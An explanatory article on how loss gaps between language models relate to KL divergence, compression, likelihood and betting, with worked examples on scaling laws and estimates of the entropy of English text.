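# Reading language model loss gaps as KL divergence and text distinguishability

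## Tokens, loss, entropy and KL divergence

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large body of human writing by having it predict each piece of text from what comes before, and they track its progress with the loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts. Loss is measured in units of information, so the difference in loss between two models is too. Researchers have used that difference to measure how far a model is from human writing, and to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell one source from another. Some have used that estimate to forecast how much computing power transformative AI, meaning AI able to remake the economy, will require. These uses all depend on a few definitions from information theory.

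### Tokens and loss

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Splitting words into parts lets a single model handle every human language as well as formulae and computer code (Arora and Goyal, 2023, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*). At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

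The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. If each word in "It rained today" is one token, the text's probability is P(It) × P(rained | It) × P(today | It rained). Multiplying thousands of small probabilities gives numbers too small to handle, so people usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Negative natural logarithm |
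|---|---|---|
| It | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| rained | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| today | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Whole text | 0.0005 | 7.601 |

The loss is the average of the last column, which is 7.601 / 3 = 2.534 nats per token. Nats are the unit of information for natural logarithms, and bits are the unit for base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds a lot if that probability was close to 0.

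Suppose a second model gives "rained" a probability of 0.04 and agrees with the first model everywhere else. Its loss on this text is 2.303 nats per token. The loss gap is the worse model's loss minus the better model's, which here is 0.231 nats per token. In practice, developers average the loss over a very large number of tokens from text they kept out of the training data.

### Entropy and KL divergence

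Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people can continue a sentence in more than one way. To separate this unavoidable part from the model's own error, treat human writing as a probability distribution. After a given prefix, let p(w) be the probability that a human writer continues with token w, and let q(w) be the model's probability for the same token. The model's expected loss at that point is the cross-entropy:

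cross-entropy = Σ p(w) · ln(1/q(w))

Since 1/q(w) equals 1/p(w) times p(w)/q(w), the logarithm splits in two:

Σ p(w) · ln(1/q(w)) = Σ p(w) · ln(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) · ln(p(w)/q(w))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the human distribution, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from human text, which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over tokens that humans write. So cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence.

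Arora and Goyal illustrate the split between entropy and KL divergence with a well-known test sentence, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader has no doubt about who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that assigns probability 1/2 each to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, all of which is KL divergence.

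A biased coin shows two further properties. Say the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a model takes it for a fair coin. The model's cross-entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 nats per toss. The coin's entropy is 0.325, and the KL divergence is the remainder:

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The tails term is negative because the model gave tails more probability than the coin does, but the sum of the two terms is never negative. If the model's probability of heads is q, its cross-entropy is −0.9 · ln q − 0.1 · ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at q = 0.9, where cross-entropy equals entropy and the KL divergence is zero. The divergence is positive for any other q, such as 0.037 nats per toss at q = 0.8 and 0.144 at q = 0.99. To prove in general that KL divergence is never negative, write it as minus the average of ln(q/p) under p.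 Because ln x is never more than x − 1, that average is at most the average of q/p − 1, which is at most zero.

KL divergence is also not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the real coin is fair and the model expects 90% heads, the divergence is 0.511 nats, compared with 0.368 when the roles are reversed. If the real coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model gives tails zero probability, the divergence is infinite, because tails will eventually come up. With those roles reversed, so that the real coin always lands heads and the model expects 90% heads, it is only 0.105 nats. Developers compute a language model's loss on human text, so human text always takes the role of the real coin.

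The entropy floor is the text's average entropy per token, which is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. A model's reducible loss is its loss above that floor. A developer can measure only the sum of the two. As Arora and Goyal stress, nobody can work out the floor from a corpus alone, because the corpus shows only which token the writer chose at each point and not which others the writer might have chosen.

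### From one token to a whole text

The same split holds for texts of any length. The model's probability for a text is a product of next-token probabilities, and so is the human probability, so the log-ratio of the two is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. Averaging that sum over human texts gives the chain rule:

KL divergence of the whole text = sum over positions of the average KL divergence of the next token

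The average at each position weights each prefix by how often humans write it. If a certain kind of prefix makes up a tenth of those at a position, and the model's KL divergence after it is 0.368 nats, those prefixes add 0.037 nats to the average.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove the matching statement for loss. For texts of n tokens, n times the loss equals the entropy plus the KL divergence, both computed over whole texts. The argument doesn't require tokens to be independent, since each probability already takes the whole prefix into account. But the prefixes always come from human text, so the model never has to continue its own writing during this measurement.

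### Comparing losses

A loss means little on its own, and two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into the same tokens. The text matters because entropy varies between texts. Legal boilerplate, for example, is easier for any model to predict than poetry. The tokens matter because the loss is an average per token. In the earlier example, "It rained today", another tokenizer might split "rained" into "rain" and "ed". If a model gives these two parts probabilities of 0.04 and 0.5, the whole text still has probability 0.0005, and the total loss is still 7.601 nats. But that total is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the loss drops from 2.534 to 1.900 nats per token.

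The standard remedy is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (loss in nats per token / ln 2)

"It rained today" is 15 bytes long, one for each letter and space. The formula gives 3/15 × 2.534/0.693 = 0.73 bits per byte with three tokens and 4/15 × 1.900/0.693 = 0.73 with four. Developers use the measure even when tokenizers hardly differ. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) uses bits per byte to compare Gopher and Chinchilla across text collections, although the two models' vocabularies share about 94% of their tokens.

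Bits per byte is not wholly neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated it for untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The scores differed even though these models had learned nothing. On English web text, a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens did best, and two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. This happens because developers build the vocabulary from real text, so common strings become single tokens and get a high probability before training starts. Bits per byte is a sound measure of how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, but it does not isolate what the model has learned.

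### Scaling laws and a running example

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes), or from model size and amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted the form L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β. Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is a constant that should correspond to the entropy of natural text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to divide it between a bigger model and more data. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show that under the best division both terms shrink as the same power of C, with exponent αβ/(α + β). The 2022 values of α and β, 0.339 and 0.285, make that exponent 0.155. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson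 (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the result in this form:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Suppose two models lie on this curve, model A trained with 10^26 operations and model B with 10^25. For A, C^(−0.155) is 10^(−4.03), and multiplying by 1070 gives a reducible loss of about 0.100 nats per token. For B, the power is 10^(−3.875) and the reducible loss is about 0.143. The loss gap is therefore about 0.043 nats per token. On this curve, a tenfold cut in compute always multiplies the reducible loss by about 1.43.

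If the entropy floor is 1.7, which is open to doubt, these reducible losses are KL divergences per token. By the chain rule, they add up to 100 nats for A and 143 nats for B over a 1,000-token text. At four bytes per token, a round figure for English, the loss gap is about 0.015 bits per byte.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the same formula. They found that the 2022 fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants raise the floor to 1.82 and the exponent to 0.178, and shrink the loss gap between A and B by about a quarter.

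| | Model A | Model B | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, operations | 10^26 | 10^25 | |
| Loss, fit used by Gundlach and colleagues | 1.800 | 1.843 | 0.043 |
| Reducible loss, same fit | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.043 |
| Reducible loss, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0.032 |

The fitted floor also depends on the formula. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) let model size and data interact, which predicted the paper's own training runs better and lowered the fitted floor on those runs from 1.75 to 1.14.

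Both models also lie far outside the range of the data. The largest equal-compute runs of Hoffmann and colleagues took 3×10^21 operations, about 1/3,000 of B's compute and 1/30,000 of A's. To study how much such extrapolations can vary, *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched for curves that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit, and extended them to 300 times the largest run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The figures for A and B are therefore illustrations for working through the formulas and comparing the results. Finding the gap between two real models requires measuring both on the same text.

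## What the loss gap between two models measures

A developer who measures two models' losses on the same text learns how much closer one is to human text than the other, without learning how close either one is. Write KL(human‖A) for model A's KL divergence per token from human text. Each model's loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's own divergence, and the entropy is the same for both. Subtracting one loss from the other removes it:

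loss of B − loss of A = KL(human‖B) − KL(human‖A)

Cao and Vempala prove the same identity for whole texts. Over n tokens, the difference between the two divergences is n times the loss gap.

For models A and B, an entropy floor of 1.7 gives divergences of 0.100 and 0.143 nats per token. A floor of 1.5 would give 0.300 and 0.343. The gap is 0.043 in both cases because the floor cancels when one divergence is subtracted from the other. Ratios do depend on the floor: B's divergence is 43% larger than A's with a floor of 1.7, but only 14% larger with a floor of 1.5. Errors in the estimated losses can still make the gap wrong, and the losses for A and B come from a fitted curve.

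The human probabilities almost drop out as well. Written out for one position, the loss gap is

Σ p(w) · ln(A(w)/B(w))

where p(w) is the human probability of token w, and A(w) and B(w) are the models' probabilities. A developer can estimate this by taking human text, looking up the two models' probabilities for each token that the writer chose, and averaging the log-ratios. In "It rained today", the log-ratio is ln 2 = 0.693 for "rained" and zero for the other two tokens, which averages to the gap of 0.231 found earlier.

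Over 1,000 tokens of human text, the gap between A and B adds up to 43 nats. This total can be interpreted exactly in terms of code length, likelihood or winnings from bets.

| Over 1,000 tokens of human text | Model A | Model B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, nats | 1,800 | 1,843 | 43 fewer for A |
| Code length, bits | 2,597 | 2,659 | 62 fewer for A |
| Probability of the text | about 10^−782 | about 10^−800 | e^43 times higher for A |
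| Final capital from a stake of 1, at odds set by B | e^43 | 1 | e^43 times more for A |

These figures are for a typical text. The log-ratio varies between passages, and B will do better than A on some of them.

### Code length

Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress text. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the actual first token, divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on to the end of the text. For "It rained today", with the original probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.25, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.10, then 0.002, then 0.0005. The compressed file is a binary number that picks out this last interval, which takes about log₂(1/0.0005) = 11 bits. The receiver decompresses the file by running the same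 model, dividing the interval in the same way and reading off the tokens.

The code length is therefore the total loss in bits, plus a small overhead. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, show that the overhead is at most two bits for the whole text, whatever its length. So training a model to reduce its loss also trains it to compress text, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. At four bytes per token, the 1,000 tokens are 32,000 bits uncompressed. A compresses them to 8.1% of that size and B to 8.3%.

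The 62 bits that A saves exclude the bits needed to store the model itself, which the receiver must already have. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), which compares 80 models by their code lengths on newly published text, also excludes model storage. Storing the model can take far more bits than its shorter codes save. If A had 100 billion more parameters than B, stored at 16 bits each, it would have to compress about 26 trillion tokens before its shorter codes made up for its extra size.

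Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse for compressors that keep texts in alphabetical order, as arithmetic coding does. Given random bits, such a compressor's decoder produces each text whose code is k bits long with probability at least 2^−k. The decoder thus defines a language model whose total loss, in bits, is no more than the average code length. Keeping the texts in order makes the model's next-token probabilities quick to compute. Without this ordering, a compressor can reach the shortest possible average length on texts that every efficient model predicts badly, if one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe that such functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, do exist.

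### Likelihood

In statistics, the likelihood of a model given a text is the probability the model assigns to it. On a typical 1,000-token text, A's likelihood is e^43 (about 5 × 10^18) times B's.

That number is so large because small advantages compound. At a typical token, A gives the writer's choice a probability 4.4% higher than B does, and 1.044 to the power of 1,000 is about e^43. The same modest difference appears in the models' perplexities, which are 6.05 for A and 6.32 for B. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among.

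Both models give the text a tiny probability, because a person might have written so many other texts. Even a huge likelihood ratio means only that A predicted this text better than B did, not that A probably wrote it or writes well. The amount of text a judge needs to pick the better model depends on how much the log-ratio varies as well as on the loss gap, so it has to be calculated separately.

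### Betting

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked for a meaning of information that did not involve codes. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives tips over a private wire and reinvests all winnings. Before each event, the gambler divides the whole capital among the possible outcomes. The share on the actual outcome comes back multiplied by the odds, and the rest is lost. In the long run, capital grows at the rate

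growth per bet = Σ p · ln(share) + Σ p · ln(odds)

where p is the true probability of each outcome. The gambler controls only the left-hand sum, which is largest when each share equals the outcome's true probability. If the bookmaker takes no cut, Kelly notes, "the gambler ignores the posted odds".

Suppose A and B each bet on the next token of a human text, dividing their capital according to their own probabilities. Subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels the odds, just as it did the entropy floor, and leaves the loss gap. A's capital therefore grows faster than B's by 0.043 nats per token, and the ratio of A's capital to B's doubles about every 16 tokens. Kelly's growth formula needs a long run of bets, but the comparison holds for any text of any length because this ratio is exactly the likelihood ratio.

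The same calculation works if B is the bookmaker and pays 1/B(w) for each unit staked on token w. A's stake is then multiplied by A(w)/B(w) at every token, and one unit typically grows to e^43 after 1,000 tokens. In general, a bettor's growth rate is the bookmaker's KL divergence from the truth minus the bettor's own. The lecture slides *Information Theory* (Tune, 2013) therefore treat good betting as minimizing KL divergence.

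In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King used bets to estimate the entropy of English. They had people bet on each next character of a text, with 27-for-1 odds on the 26 letters and the space. Someone who spreads their money evenly neither wins nor loses at these odds. Each doubling of capital corresponds to one bit saved relative to a code that treats all characters alike and uses log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits for each. The experiment put the entropy at about 1.34 bits per character. This estimate tends to be too high because the bettors did not know the true probabilities, so it also includes the KL divergence between those probabilities and their bets.

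The betting interpretation of the loss gap assumes that gamblers reinvest their winnings. Kelly considers a gambler who can bet one dollar a week but cannot reinvest. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, which is the most probable outcome when the odds are equal. Two gamblers using models that always agree on the most probable token would then earn the same amount, whatever the loss gap between the models.

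### The divergence between the models

The loss gap is the average of the log-ratio ln(A(w)/B(w)) over text written by humans. It is easy to confuse with KL(A‖B), the KL divergence of B from A, which averages the same log-ratio over text written by A.

A fair coin shows how far apart the two can be. Let A predict 60% heads and B predict 40%. Each model has a loss of 0.714 nats per toss, against an entropy of 0.693, so each is 0.020 nats from the truth and the loss gap is zero. But the divergence between them is

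0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081 nats

The real coin is fair, but model A predicts 60% heads and model B predicts 40%. Each head favors A by ln 1.5 and each tail favors B by the same amount, so neither gains in the long run on the real coin. On tosses that follow A's prediction, 60% are heads and A has the lower average loss. Each prediction is 10 percentage points from the truth, in opposite directions, so the two are 20 points apart. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in probability, the models are about four times as far from each other as from the truth.

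The loss gap can also be much larger than the divergence between the models. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, A predicts 60%, and B predicts 50%. The loss gap is then 0.142 nats per toss, but KL(A‖B) is only 0.020 nats. The two predictions are close to each other, but both are far from the true probability, and B's is farther.

Subtracting one average from the other shows when they coincide:

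loss gap − KL(A‖B) = Σ (p(w) − A(w)) · ln(A(w)/B(w))

The first factor is A's error and the second is B's departure from A. The sum, averaged over positions, is zero when the two factors are unrelated, meaning that B makes A's errors plus further unrelated ones. For example, B might predict 60% heads on every toss of a fair coin, while A predicts 60% on odd-numbered tosses and the correct 50% on even-numbered ones. The loss gap and KL(A‖B) are then both 0.010 nats per toss. They are also equal if A is perfect, because A's text then has the same distribution as human text. If B is a noisier version of A in this sense, which their losses alone can't establish, KL(A‖B) for the two language models is 0.043 nats per token.

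Real models can become less alike while they all improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, the KL divergence between the models rose sharply while each model's loss kept falling. Afterwards, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. The models disagreed most on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns.

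*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows how to estimate both quantities from the same human texts. The method uses the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each text. The log-ratio's average over the texts is the loss gap, and half its variance approximates the KL divergence between the models if both are close to the source of the texts. For the fair coin, the log-ratio is ln 1.5 or −ln 1.5 with equal probability. Its average is zero and half its variance is 0.082, very close to the true divergence of 0.081.

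Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used this method to estimate the KL divergence between fully trained versions of a 410-million-parameter model with different seeds. They estimated about 0.11 bits per byte, roughly seven times the loss gap of 0.015 bits per byte between A and B. Changing a small model's seed can therefore change its predictions much more than a tenfold increase in compute changes the loss.

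Which quantity to use depends on the purpose. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, and they want the copy to behave like the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore separates capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, such as the KL divergence between the original and the copy. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often compression changes a model's most probable token. The rate was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier varied about fourfold across models and kinds of text. At a divergence of 0.043 nats per token, the multipliers imply that between 3% and 12% of top choices change. These percentages don't measure how many of the changes are for the worse.

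### Which predictions improved

Code length, likelihood and betting all measure how well a model predicts human text as a whole, so gains in one place can offset losses in another. Tan and colleagues report code length as a percentage of the original file size. Across 14 categories of text, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B nearly tie, averaging 6.26% and 6.24%. But Gemma is ahead on news (7.68% against 8.25%) and Qwen is ahead on mathematics papers (5.78% against 6.22%), so a different mix of texts could put either model ahead overall. Each of these differences is at least twice the gap between A and B, which is 0.19 percentage points in the same units.

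The same thing can happen within a single text. A's lead of 43 nats might come from giving each of the 1,000 tokens a probability 4.4% higher than B does, or from giving ten tokens a probability of 74% where B gives 1%, and matching B on the other 990. If those ten tokens are the answers to arithmetic problems, A has a skill that B lacks, yet the loss gap is the same in both cases.

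## Whether the loss above the floor is a distance from human text

The entropy floor cancels when a developer compares two models, but not when the developer measures how far one model is from human text. Developers usually fit a scaling law, take its constant E as the floor, and treat the rest of the loss as KL divergence. For model A this gives 1.800 − 1.7 = 0.100 nats per token. The subtraction is valid if human text has a definite probability distribution, that distribution has a definite entropy per token, and E is a good estimate of that entropy.

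### The distribution and its entropy

If the distribution of human text is defined as the set of texts that exist, the floor is far too low. Suppose a corpus holds a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the distribution picks one of them at random. Its entropy is ln(10^9) = 20.7 nats, or 0.02 nats per token. The entropy per token is so low because the first dozen or so tokens usually identify the document, and the rest of it is then certain. Nearly all of A's loss would count as divergence, and a model could do well only by memorizing the corpus.

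The distribution of human text therefore has to include texts that people could have written but didn't. Nobody can observe how often those would occur, so the distribution is a modelling assumption. It also depends on which kinds of writing it includes and in what proportions.

The entropy rate is the limit of the next token's entropy as the context gets longer. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that extra context never increases the next token's entropy on average. Since entropy also can't be negative, the limit exists for any source whose statistics stay the same throughout. Real documents don't meet this condition, because their openings differ from their endings. But for documents of a fixed length, we can instead use the entropy of the whole document divided by its length, which always exists and also works with the chain rule.

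A more serious problem is that a model with limited context can't reach the entropy rate. For example, a source might have two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. For each document, it picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Someone who has seen many tosses knows which coin it is, and the entropy of the next toss is 0.325 nats. Someone who can see only the previous toss should predict a repeat with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which gives a loss of 0.471 nats. A scaling law fitted to predictors that see only the previous toss would put the floor at 0.471 nats, although even the best of them is 0.146 nats per toss from the source.

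### What the fitted constant measures

The Direct Approach, a forecast of the computing power that transformative AI will need, treats E as the entropy of text. One critic objected that E is only the loss that a particular architecture, trained in a particular way on particular data, would approach with unlimited size and data, and that another architecture could have a different limit. The forecast's author accepted this description but replied that the limit is the true entropy if the class of models is rich enough, because entropy can be defined as the lowest loss that predictors approach as their capacity grows without bound. The author conceded that real models might never reach that entropy, partly because of their limited context.

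If models in the class can come arbitrarily close to the human distribution, and training finds them, their loss approaches the entropy of human text. Arora and Goyal make this assumption when they equate the constant E with the entropy of language, though they warn that its value holds only for one architecture, training strategy and tokenizer. But E is an estimate of the limit, obtained by extending a curve beyond the models that researchers have trained.

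*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits a scaling law in a case where the true floor is known. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a small number of active features. A large enough one can do this perfectly, so the true floor is zero, yet the scaling law fitted substantially worse without a constant term. The paper suggests that some parts of the activity have little structure, and that the error on them shrinks very slowly as the autoencoder grows. On pure random noise, error fell as size to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on activity from the small language model GPT-2 small. With an exponent of −0.04, a tenfold increase in size removes only 9% of the error, so the remaining error is easy to mistake for a constant. Text could also contain slow components, such as facts that writers rarely mention, and a fitted E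 would count some of the loss on them as entropy.

### What an error in E does

Suppose the true floor is 1.65 nats per token, 0.05 below the fitted value. The error is only 3% of the floor but half of A's estimated distance from human text. The table also includes a third model on the same curve, trained with 10^27 operations.

| Nats per token | Floor of 1.70 | Floor of 1.65 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
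| Distance of B (10^25 operations) | 0.143 | 0.193 | 35% |
| Distance of A (10^26 operations) | 0.100 | 0.150 | 50% |
| Distance of the third model (10^27 operations) | 0.070 | 0.120 | 71% |
| Loss gap between A and B | 0.043 | 0.043 | none |

The same error matters more for better models because their reducible loss is smaller. If the floor is 1.65 and the fitted curve is otherwise right, a model on that curve will stay at least 0.05 nats per token from human text, however much compute it uses.

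Published floors differ by more than 0.05. The refit of the 2022 data raised the floor to 1.82, which is above A's loss on the original curve. Subtracting the new floor from that loss would give A a KL divergence of −0.02, but KL divergence can't be negative. A floor from one fit therefore can't be combined with losses from another. If a real model's loss is reliably below a proposed floor on the same text, that floor is too high.

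Some bounds on the distance don't need E. A's divergence from human text is at least zero, so B's is at least the loss gap of 0.043. This argument doesn't work for the best available model, because there is no better one to compare it with, but pooling several models can produce a better predictor. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) did this in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, using models that differ only in their random seeds. They averaged the models' log-probabilities for each token and rescaled the results so that the probabilities summed to 1.

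Their largest set of this kind consisted of three models with 9.7 billion parameters each. On recent web text, the models' average loss was 0.446 nats per byte, and the pool's was 0.435. The pool's loss can't be lower than the text's entropy either, so the models must be at least 0.011 nats per byte from human text on average, or about 0.04 nats per token at four bytes per token. This bound is weak because pooling doesn't reveal errors that all three models share. Even with a floor of 0.334 nats per byte, the highest the researchers considered for this text, the average distance would be about ten times as large.

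### Estimates of the entropy of English

Entropy estimates based on prediction include the predictor's own error, so they tend to fall as predictors improve. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text and estimated the entropy at about 1 bit per character. He thought it levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the data also fitted a continuing decline toward zero, in proportion to one over the square root of the context length.

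Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, replaced Shannon's guessers with four language models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's code length for the next token of real text after contexts of different lengths. On web text, the average code length was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The average also kept falling on Wikipedia articles, but it seemed to plateau on poetry.

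Part of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty. A code length is an upper bound on entropy, so this curve can't show what value the entropy itself approaches. But Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters in web text, without using a model, and found weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart, so the long-range structure is a property of the text. They infer that any plateau for web text must be below half a bit per character, and they don't rule out that the entropy falls to zero, though more slowly than Hilberg's formula predicts. If it does fall to zero, a model's entire loss with unlimited context is divergence from human text.

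The floor also depends on the kind of text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured the total loss of a 70-billion-parameter model on 925 stories posted on Reddit. It grew by 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character. The rate was lower for children's stories and higher for poetry. A floor of 1.7 nats per token for a mixed corpus is therefore not a floor for fiction or for scientific papers.

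Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made two estimates of the floor by extrapolating the losses of existing models. For educational web pages with at most 512 bytes of context, their estimate was 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. For web pages collected in August 2026, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, their central estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits.

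| Estimate | Text and context | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| Cover and King, bets | English prose | 1.34 |
| Shannon, guesses | English prose, about 100 characters | about 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues, loss of one model | Fiction from Reddit, whole stories | about 1 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, best model's loss | Educational web pages, up to 512 bytes | 0.638 |
| E of 1.7 nats per token, at four bytes per token | Mixed training corpus | 0.613 |
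| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, extrapolated | Educational web pages, up to 512 bytes | 0.593 |
| Scheibner and colleagues, inferred plateau | Web text, about 10,000 characters | below 0.5 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, extrapolated | Recent web pages, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.458 (0.375 to 0.481) |

The rows differ in text, context and method, so they can't show how much of the decline each one causes. The range in the last row alone is too wide for measuring A's distance. At four bytes per token, it spans 0.29 nats per token, about three times A's estimated distance and nearly seven times the loss gap between A and B. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

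The problem remains at longer contexts. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) used values from the published curve of Scheibner and colleagues to estimate the noise at long contexts as about 0.02 bits per character, or 0.055 nats per token, which is again more than the gap between A and B. A's figure of 0.100 nats per token is useful for working through formulas, but as a measured distance from human text it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

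### Text that is easy to write and hard to predict

Entropy does not depend on how much computation a prediction requires. Cao and Vempala illustrate this with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The number determines its factors, so the entropy of the answer is zero, but a model has to factor the number to predict the answer. Computers can easily factor an eleven-digit number, but cryptographers commonly assume that no efficient method exists for factoring the product of two very large random primes. A program can still easily write such a sentence by picking two primes, multiplying them, and putting the product before the factors.

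Suppose the primes have 300 digits each. A model that can't factor the product, and so gives each digit of the first prime a probability of 1/10, has a loss of 300 × ln 10 = 691 nats on that prime. It can then find the other prime by division. If the sentence gave the primes first and the product last, the model could multiply them, and its total loss could come very close to the entropy. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss in either order.

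Cao and Vempala formalize the example by assuming that no efficient algorithm can factor such products more than 1% of the time once the primes are large enough. Under this assumption, they prove that any efficient next-token model produces a distribution at least 0.99 away from that of the sentences, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in models trained on a rule that is easy to run forwards but, researchers believe, hard to reverse. The models' loss reached the entropy when they predicted in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse. Chess data was also harder to predict in reverse order.

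The lowest loss any practical model can reach may therefore be higher than the entropy. A scaling law fitted to practical models would at best find this higher floor, and the loss above it would leave out part of the KL divergence. The missing part can still be easy to detect, because anyone who multiplies the model's proposed factors will see that they are wrong, even though no practical model could have found the right ones.

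Nobody knows how much this adds to the loss on ordinary text. Factoring itself adds almost nothing. A corpus would need one of these 300-digit examples about every 14,000 tokens to raise the average loss by 0.05 nats per token. Solutions to puzzles and the results of long calculations pose the same problem on a smaller scale and are more common. The factoring example proves that unreachable loss can exist, but it gives no reason to think that such loss is a large part of E.

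### Predicting as well as a human

A model can predict human text better than people do and still be far from matching it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested 60 people on the task that language models train for. The participants guessed each next token in random passages from the web and saw the right answer after each guess. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every participant.

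Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses, and they were right 26% to 32% of the time. Part of the gap may be due to people's unfamiliarity with tokens, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. They also cite an earlier study using a podcast transcript, in which 50 people together got 28% right and GPT-2 got 36%.

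Accuracy ignores most of a prediction, so a second experiment estimated people's loss. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the token that actually came next, then

h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, including y. Suppose someone thinks that one alternative is twice as likely as y, another is equally likely, and nothing else is possible. The ratios add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the person gives y a probability of 1/4.

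Shlegeris and colleagues drew the alternative tokens from GPT-2 small to avoid asking about every token, and weighted the answers to correct for how often the model picks each one. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons. Their estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

This second result is less certain than the first. The method tends to underestimate loss, by up to half a bit in tests on models, which favors the human participants. But participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and being poor at judging probabilities raises a person's estimated loss. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is high but that they can't measure it precisely.

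People write more coherently than these small models but predict text worse. To write, a person only has to find one good continuation, but to predict well they have to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, including names and facts they may never have come across.

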